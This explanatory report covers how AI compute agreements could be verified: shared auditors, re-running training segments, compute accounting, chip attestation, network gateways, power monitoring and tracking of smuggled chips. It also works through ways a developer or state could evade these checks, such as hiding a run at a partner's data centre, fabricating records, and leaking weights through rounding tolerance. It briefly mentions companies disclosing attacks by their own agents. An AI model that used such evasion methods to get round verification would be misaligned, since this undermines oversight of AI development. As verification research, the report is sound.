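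*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers pause work together when a frontier model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers or outsiders may run. The failed model's developer stops training or releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Meanwhile, the first developer contains the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Developers resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

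Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange a pause: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share one auditor, or be legally required to pause. With a shared auditor, each developer's contract gives the auditor the right to tell the other developers when that developer's model fails, and gives the developer the right to be told when theirs fail.

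A, B and C could use the same contract for their cap, with a breach of the cap replacing a failed test. The auditor would count operations the same way at all three companies and could report a breach without sharing any company's records. The premises about telling the other parties and checking them equally would then largely hold, though a flaw in the auditor's method would affect all three checks.

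The scheme also makes it easier for a company to be honest about failing a test, because it loses much less ground if its rivals pause too. But the rivals have to pause over a fault they did not cause, so false alarms do more harm. If six developers each test five models a year, and safe models fail by mistake 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause in a year is about 45 per cent. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett want the threshold for failure to be very high, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model, and they leave open how to balance the two. They also do not define which models count as "similar", so a rival that wanted to keep training would argue that its own model was different.

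By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of the scheme. Outside evaluators test their models, OpenAI has paused training after incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed attacks by their own agents. Alaga and Schuett suggest such disclosure as one way to notify rivals. But no known contract lets an evaluator trigger a pause at other companies, and each company decides for itself when to resume.

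METR comes closest to being a shared auditor. When Alaga and Schuett wrote, METR, then called ARC Evals, had already tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It now works inside both companies, but under separate agreements, on different subjects and with different access. The proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another would move practice further from the scheme.

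### Company C moves its work

Suppose A, B and C do hire one auditor, which must report any breach to all three within a week. C then partners with P, a cloud company that owns 300,000 chips and has not joined the agreement. C sends P its training code and the weights of its newest model, and 20 of C's engineers move to P's data centre. There they train the model with another 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The run passes the cap after about 96 days and finishes after 145.

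At C's offices, the evaluators see nothing unusual. The largest run in the logs used 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the chips are busy serving customers, and the remaining staff honestly describe the projects they know about. The partnership does not raise suspicion, because AI companies often rent computing from others. The auditor tells A and B that C has kept to the cap.

The false premise is that the evaluators can see all the relevant work. C showed them records that were correct but incomplete. The other premises hold, since the cap is precise and the auditor was free to report a breach to A and B, who were ready to respond.

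C might also try to exploit the rule by having P train the model on its own account and then license it to C. C could then claim that it had carried out no forbidden run. The rule should therefore count any run that C pays for, supplies with weights or code, or has a right to benefit from. C would have to declare its partners, and its contracts with them would have to give the auditor access to the partners' records and staff. A 1962 law gives US bank regulators a similar power to examine services that other companies perform for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

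Evaluators at C's offices could also look for traces of undeclared work, if they are allowed to read its contracts and accounts. At $2 per chip-hour, the run at P would cost about $2.1 billion, a large sum to hide. But P might accept free use of the finished model instead of money. The evaluators would then need to check outgoing transfers of weights and ask where the 20 engineers had gone.

A stronger fix would require C to trace every model its staff use to a logged training run. C would then have to explain the origin of the new model when it comes back from P. A sudden improvement alone would prove little, since a better training method could also explain it, but C would struggle to justify a model with no training history. If C invented a history, the evaluators could ask for the checkpoints and try to reproduce part of the run.

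C could avoid even this by leaving the model at P and letting only the 20 engineers use it there. If C and P both lied about the arrangement, A and B would need evidence that neither company could edit, such as signed reports from P's chips. If P had hidden the site, A and B could look for signs of its power use and chip purchases instead.

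## Checking what declared data centres are computing

C's forbidden run at P's data centre went unnoticed because the auditor saw only C's records. If the companies close this gap by requiring C to declare P's chips as well as its own, an inspector can visit the site and count the chips. The inspector still has to find out what they computed, and C won't hand its model, code and training data to someone who also works with its rivals.

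A declaration is *correct* if what it states is true and *complete* if nothing is missing. For computing, a declaration is correct if the chips did the work their owner reported. It is incomplete if the owner also used those chips for something else or has other chips that it never reported. Baker and colleagues add a separate check on whether the declared work obeys the rule. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

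### From a register to a repeated calculation

Many current schemes build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit wanted to assure governments, without exposing developers' models or data, that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips for a forbidden training run. *Firmware*, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply so that nobody could collect a large untracked stock.

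In a scheme of this type, company A first registers its chips by listing the type, serial number and location of each one. Inspectors check a random selection on site.

During training, A saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and *commits* to it, along with the code and data used since the previous one. A does this by computing a *hash* of each file, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A gives the inspector the hashes and keeps the files. The inspector learns nothing useful about the model from the hashes, but they stop A from swapping the files later.

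The inspector then *samples* the run by choosing random segments, each covering the training between two checkpoints. A takes the files for those segments to a facility that both sides trust, where staff confirm that the files match the hashes. Chips there *re-run* each segment from its earlier checkpoint, using the declared code and data, and *compare* the result with the later checkpoint. The inspector learns only whether the two match.

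Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could trust the same facility. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so the inspected side can't rig the result. The inspected side controls the building around them, blocks all unauthorised communication and checks what people carry out. An inspector who leaves with 30 verdicts of "match" or "no match" takes out 30 bits of information, far too little to contain a useful part of the model. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security, but both sides still have to trust the guards.

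Re-running a small part of the work can be enough to expose false records. Suppose A divides a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 segments and has invented a tenth of them. The chance that 30 random segments include at least one invented segment is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. Re-running those 30 would take 1,000 chips about 22 days. More checks are needed when a smaller share of the records is false. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would expose an operator who misreports one record in 1,000, again with 96 per cent confidence, however many records there are.

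*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a scheme that combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-running. In training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the scheme added minimal work for the trainer. It also lets an inspector check whether a run used particular data, which would help verify compliance with a rule against training on, say, dangerous biological data. Frontier models are much larger, however, and a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass a re-run even though the training did not happen as described. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fabrications as an unsolved research problem.

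A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle replace the shared facility. It would let A convince an inspector that it had performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But such proofs still take too much computing to be practical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about half an hour of computing to prove one step of a fairly small language model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 41 days. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, also finds that the proofs require too much computing for routine use on large models.

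### Why repeated calculations differ

Comparing the results is difficult because AI chips often give different answers when they repeat a calculation. Chips round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a chip that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. AI chips split long sums into many parts, and the order in which they add them can change with the type of chip, the software version or the number of customers using the model.

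These tiny differences can change what a model writes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who gave one model the same input 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs.

Engineers can force a chip to add numbers in a fixed order, but *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this gives up some of the parallel processing that makes AI chips fast. Cankaya and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published software that gives identical results, reportedly with little loss of speed. Even then, the inspector needs the same hardware and settings as the company, or an exact simulation of them.

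Otherwise, the inspector has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues do this for *inference*, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the company and the inspector use the same *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Only rounding differences then remain. The inspector's trusted copy of the model reads an answer from the company's logs and scores every token that could have come next. Each token in the answer gets a divergence:

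divergence = score of the token that the inspector's copy would choose − score of the token in the answer

The divergence is zero when the two agree, as they did for more than 98 per cent of tokens. It is usually small when they differ because rounding changed a close choice. The inspector averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest operation produces. Three hundred tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a compressed copy. A slight change in how randomly the model chose its words was harder to detect when the range had to cover two types of chip.

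Training is harder to repeat because each small difference carries over into the next step. Inspectors therefore re-run short segments and accept a result close enough to the saved checkpoint. Any tolerance lets a cheat hide changes no larger than ordinary rounding errors.

### Balancing the compute account

Re-running samples shows that A did the work it declared, but A might have done other work too. To check this, the inspector can draw up an account of everything the chips could have done and subtract what A has declared. Suppose one of A's sites has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which achieve 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days:

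100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

A has declared one training run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which leaves about 0.6 × 10²⁶ unaccounted for. Serving customers, small experiments and abandoned runs could make up the difference. A would have to declare these too, so that the inspector can sample them in the same way.

The weakest figure in this account is the 40 per cent, known as the *utilisation*. It varies with the model, the software and the skill of the engineers, and small changes have a large effect on the balance:

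| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Left after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| **35 per cent** | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 × 10²⁶ |
| **40 per cent** | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| **45 per cent** | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

If A can persuade the inspector that its chips achieved only 32 per cent utilisation, no computation is left unexplained. Across A's 300,000 chips, the difference between 35 and 45 per cent over a year is 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost enough for a run at the cap of 10²⁷. If the inspector could measure utilisation to within one percentage point either way, the range would shrink to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, far too few for a hidden run above the cap.

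Baker and colleagues would look for declared jobs that seem needlessly slow, chips that draw more power than those jobs require, and power patterns that don't fit the jobs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a record of power use. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), that limit becomes much tighter once the inspector can re-run the declared work.

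Repeated work makes the account even harder to check. When a chip fails, a training run usually returns to its last checkpoint and redoes the lost work. Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped 419 times in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues use this to estimate one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would fail about 48 times a day. If each failure led to five minutes of repeated work, the run would spend four hours a day on repeats, and its 2.5 × 10²⁶ useful operations would require 3.0 × 10²⁶ in total. That would leave only about 0.1 × 10²⁶ operations to explain. An honest company would want credit for these repeats, but allowing it would let a dishonest company claim repeats that never happened. The inspector therefore has to sample the restart records as well, and the parties have to agree whether the cap covers all operations or only useful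 ones.

The same work could also appear in two accounts. If C and P each list the same run under their own chips, that run explains the activity at both sites, leaving one site free to do something else. Commitments help reveal this because the same hashes would appear twice.

### The six layers

An inspector who suspects that the account is wrong needs evidence from other sources. Baker and colleagues' six layers, which they published in July 2025, rely on the chips, on devices attached to them and on the people who work with them:

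| Layer | What it depends on | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | Hardware that its owner cannot secretly alter, from a supply chain both sides trust | On sale, but not secure enough against a hostile government |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have examined, and secure facilities to analyse the data | Components exist; developers are building a pilot |
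| **Sensors for power and other signals** | Sensors the operator cannot reach, and good estimates of what honest work looks like | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Enough people who know about a violation and are willing to report it | States could start now |
| **Interviews with staff** | Participants' inability to lie convincingly | States could start now |
| **National intelligence** | Spies, intercepted messages and access to computer systems | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

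States would need little preparation to set up the verification layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues can't say how well these would work, because a small, loyal team might keep a secret for years. The technical layers could provide more precise evidence, but for now a determined state could probably defeat them.

### Chips that sign their own reports

In *chip attestation*, a chip reports its identity, its state or its work, and signs the report with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the report and that nobody has altered it. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have some of the features this requires. They start only with approved firmware (*secure boot*) and can sign a statement about their configuration. They also support *confidential computing*, which protects a job from the machine's owner and confirms which program ran. The UK's AI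 Security Institute has used such features to run safety evaluations confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit.

Cloud companies use these features to protect customers from one another, but an arms-control inspector would need them to withstand attacks by the chips' owner, which might be a government with laboratories for taking chips apart. Baker and colleagues cite a report in which Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

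Scale is another difficulty. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that confidential computing on H100s did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin systems would protect a whole rack of 72 chips, but a run on 100,000 chips would span almost 1,400 racks.

*Secure governance hardware* does the checking in a separate device. In one widely discussed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a small processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that goes in or out. It could count operations, identify the training data by its hashes and certify that the chip did not do certain work. If somebody forced the enclosure open, the device would erase its keys and perhaps disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones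 to compromise on security. Some versions could also switch a chip off unless an outside authority kept renewing its licence, and governments will resist giving foreigners that power.

Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. A government could open and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so designers should aim to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find. A secret weakness introduced during design or manufacture would be worse, because every chip in the production run would have it.

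### Watching the wires

Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering customers in text requires little. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else, so that they could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This limit may not work for long, because new training methods need much less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

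Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for the cables that link a data centre to the outside world. It hashes the content that passes in either direction and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm nothing else gets out. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility and show which declared job it belonged to. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The gateway also smooths the timing of the traffic and overwrites spare fields in which an operator might hide a message.

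The largest remaining gap comes from the tolerance for rounding, which could still let a model's answers carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Even at that rate, a site with 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would mostly close this gap. The gateway also can't detect hidden work that stays inside the building or a disk that somebody carries out, so it has to be combined with guards and a compute account.

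Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, because the parts are comparatively cheap.

### What a power cable reveals

Training and inference also draw power in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp trained a program to recognise these patterns in the current a chip draws. Kimpson reports that the program distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for types of model it had not seen, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from nine types of chip. When both teams tried to disguise training, their programs usually still detected it, but Rahman and Tajdari's detected only 43 per cent of cases with one unfamiliar disguise.

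In November, Kimpson tried the opposite approach, which needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current drawn by a single H200 chip while it did permitted work or sat idle, and fitted a program to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

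At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for the thousands of chips that would behave strangely at once during a large forbidden run. Nobody has tested this approach yet. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million weights, but a commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and an inspector would have to record all of these in advance.

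An alarm means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared, which might be harmless. Missing a violation is more dangerous. If the operator runs training while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the monitor may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and occasionally run known training jobs to confirm that the monitor still detects them.

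Larger trials have begun, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, a hardware engineering company. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its reports should be more informative than the companies' own descriptions.

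### What is ready to use

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness. The table shows those that bear most directly on what declared chips are doing:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Deployable now** | Cloud companies' billing records; recognising training when the operator cooperates; rough power monitoring; inspections on site |
| **Near-term engineering** | Recognising training that an operator tries to disguise; attestation based on existing commercial features |
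| **Needs research** | Counting operations on the chip; proofs of how a company trained a model; governance processors; attestation that withstands a hostile state |
| **Speculative** | Training runs that start only if several governments approve them cryptographically |

The methods that a treaty between rivals would most need still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counting of operations on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies began now, this method would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Re-running computations may be ready sooner because it can use existing chips, as Amodo's pilot does.

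Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement that took effect in 2027 could rely on inspectors who count chips, read job logs and interview engineers, while also trying out sensors and the re-running of computations. This would be much more intrusive than the methods researchers hope to build, and a state with secrets to protect may refuse it for that reason.

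### Confirming which model is in use

A rule may also require a model to pass certain tests before companies use it. The inspector then has to know that the model in use is the one evaluators examined. Companies sometimes substitute a cheaper version to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 services did not statistically match those from the original weights.

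The strictest check compares hashes. The evaluator records a hash of the weights during the test, and the chips that later run the model sign a report containing the hash of the weights in their memory. Scher and Thiergart would use confidential computing for both stages, so that the chips could confirm the code and weights were the same. But even the smallest update changes the hash completely, so the inspector can't tell from a mismatch whether A has fixed a minor fault or taught the model something dangerous.

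If the chips' reports can't be trusted, the inspector can compare answers instead. The evaluators keep a copy of the tested model in the trusted facility, choose random answers from A's logs and measure the divergence as before. A faster method from Karvonen and colleagues compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect a compressed copy of the model from only two tokens. But it can't prove that the approved model wrote the text, because a cheat could produce the text some other way and then run the approved model over it to create matching records.

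An outsider with no access to logs can only query the model as a customer would. *One Token Is Enough* investigates whether one-token answers to trivial questions form a stable fingerprint of a model. It notes that simpler comparisons of outputs easily go wrong because the same service varies from one moment to the next. An outsider also can't query a model that A's staff use only internally.

A model whose weights match perfectly may still behave differently from how it did in the tests, because A can give it new instructions, connect it to new tools or switch off a safeguard without changing the weights. The evaluators therefore have to hash these settings too, and test the model again when A changes them.

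## Finding chips and data centres that were never declared

Inspectors could re-run every calculation at company A's declared sites, find no discrepancy, and still miss a warehouse of chips that A left off its list. Checks on declared work can show that a declaration is correct without showing that it is complete, and a careful cheat would follow the rules at its declared sites. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq visited declared nuclear sites while the government worked on a bomb in buildings it had not declared.

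*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals focus more on controlling chips already under inspection than on bringing new chips under inspection or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

### How much a hidden cluster could do

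Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieving 40 per cent of that speed. In a year they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

Ten thousand chips drawing 1.4 kW each, including cooling and networking, need about 14 MW, which is small for the industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, Elon Musk's company xAI plans 1.2 million newer chips for its Colossus 2 site.

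The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations. Reaching it in one year would take about 80,000 chips and 111 MW of power. But in less than four months, the cluster could repeat the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers rarely disclose figures for their newest models, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the cluster four years.

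Whether a small hidden cluster could break an agreement therefore depends heavily on where negotiators set the limit. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and the loosest allow up to 10²⁷. A hundred chips in a shipping container would pass 10²⁴ in under ten months but would need about 800 years to reach 10²⁷.

The chips don't have to share a building either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. If a state split its 10,000 chips among ten sites, each would draw only 1.4 MW. If the slower links between sites cut the chips' speed from 40 to 30 per cent of their maximum, the run would take only a third longer, and the chips would be in ten ordinary buildings instead of a conspicuous one.

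Better algorithms help a cheat even more. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years. The hidden cluster could perform that many in one year. Negotiators can lower the cap to keep up, but with each reduction, smaller hidden sites could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its *enforcement breaking point*.

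### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories for the newest chips. Inspectors there could record each chip's serial number and follow the chip through packaging to its data centre. This would work for one chip as well as for 10,000, and inspectors could notice a missing delivery within weeks.

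Production records help less with chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a database that links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. They think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips at most. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could complete twelve runs at the cap in a year, although one owner is unlikely to have them all.

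Even an inventory that counted 99 per cent of the 20.2 million chips would miss 202,000, enough for two training runs at the cap in a year.

Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because there are tens of thousands of data centres and only a small fraction hold AI chips. The simplest method is a chip register with spot checks, plus cameras and guards to make sure chips don't leave between visits. Governments could start this now, and it would be easier if owners kept their chips in a few large, monitored facilities.

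Chips could also report their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The check takes seconds and works on a single chip. However, anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the approved site. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to withstand a hostile government were at least two years away, and new designs then take more than a year to make up most of the chips in use.

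### What smuggling shows about tracking

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, provide a practical test of finding undeclared chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules.

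Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and enough for eight training runs at the cap in a year if one developer controlled it all.

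Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been diverted to China by combining two estimates, one based on chips that went missing on the way to customers and the other on sales in China's grey market. For the first, indictments and news investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators detect 80 per cent of diversions, the true total is about 350,000, but if they detect 10 per cent, it is 2.8 million. These totals are not adjusted for false allegations or chips that never reached China. Epoch AI considers both detection rates possible and uses a median of 25 per cent.

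The analysis firm SemiAnalysis later estimated, in November, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by counting only the power the chips themselves draw. At 1.4 kW per chip, which allows for cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million chips.

Even a manufacturer can struggle to find its own chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the cap within a year. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of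 the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia stopped selling to it after some inspections were obstructed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

In another case, US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro deceived auditors by presenting substitute servers and moving identification labels onto them. An inspector who verified a signed statement of identity produced by each chip would be harder to fool than one who reads labels. The alleged shipments to China included $510 million worth of servers in April and May 2025. Prosecutors brought charges ten months later, in March 2026, and a hidden cluster could have finished a training run in that time.

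A treaty might work better than export controls, because China never agreed to the controls and selling the restricted chips is legal there. Both parties to a treaty would have to help track the chips. But a government that decided to cheat could use its customs service, police and spies, which few smugglers can do.

US law does not yet require chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In early December 2025, several lawmakers hoped to attach proposals on chip exports to the annual defence bill, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported. A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, including a requirement that manufacturers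 report suspected diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Nvidia acted first, announcing on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its free and previously optional tracking tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's stock. The article also reports that Nvidia plans physical checks but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

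Tracking also has to cover who uses the chips. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia legally, and Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing. If each state declared only the chips on its own territory, its declaration would leave out those its companies rent abroad. The US Commerce Department said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and a separate bill would let it regulate remote use.

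### Searching for buildings, heat and power

If tracking fails, a verifier can look for the data centre itself. Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly the signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
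| **1,000** | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Analysts can recognise a 10 MW site by its cooling, because the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres and only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Infrared images can add evidence, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, but factories give off heat too. Analysts may spot a new site during construction, months before the chips start running. They would have no such warning if a state put the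 chips in an old factory that already had heavy power lines and cooling.

Electricity meter records can reveal, within days, a site that draws the same power day and night, as a data centre might. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have similarly flat demand, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The verifier also needs to get the records from the utility. A cheating state could falsify them, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them at all.

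Inspectors looking for small sites would also have too many candidates to check. Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres are large enough to hold 1,000 H100-equivalents. At 100 visits a week, inspectors would need almost six years to visit 30,000. A hidden site also might not look like a data centre from outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 that a state actively conceals. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure for undisguised sites rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, suggesting that searches may work only for sites with more than 50,000 chips. The 80,000 chips needed to break the cap in a year would exceed that threshold if they were all in one building, but not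 if they were divided evenly among eight.

### Paper trails and people

Large purchases leave records in several countries, and a smuggler may not falsify all of them consistently. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't show who has the chips. Juniewicz published this finding in September 2026, long after many of the chips would have arrived.

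Procurement notices can reveal much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit, used Chinese government records to trace 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million that universities and research institutes had bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. It could count only chips named in the records, and a secret military project would be unlikely to publish notices for the chips it wanted.

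A finished model may also carry traces of the hardware it was trained on. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed models released by Chinese developers and found signs that some had been trained on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. DePue could not tell whether the chips were in China or rented abroad. The method also needs the model's weights, so it would miss a model that its developer kept secret.

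Changes in staffing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. An analyst today could look for AI engineers who suddenly stop publishing or change employers together. Such changes might take months to notice and would usually have innocent explanations, but spotting them doesn't depend on the size of the building.

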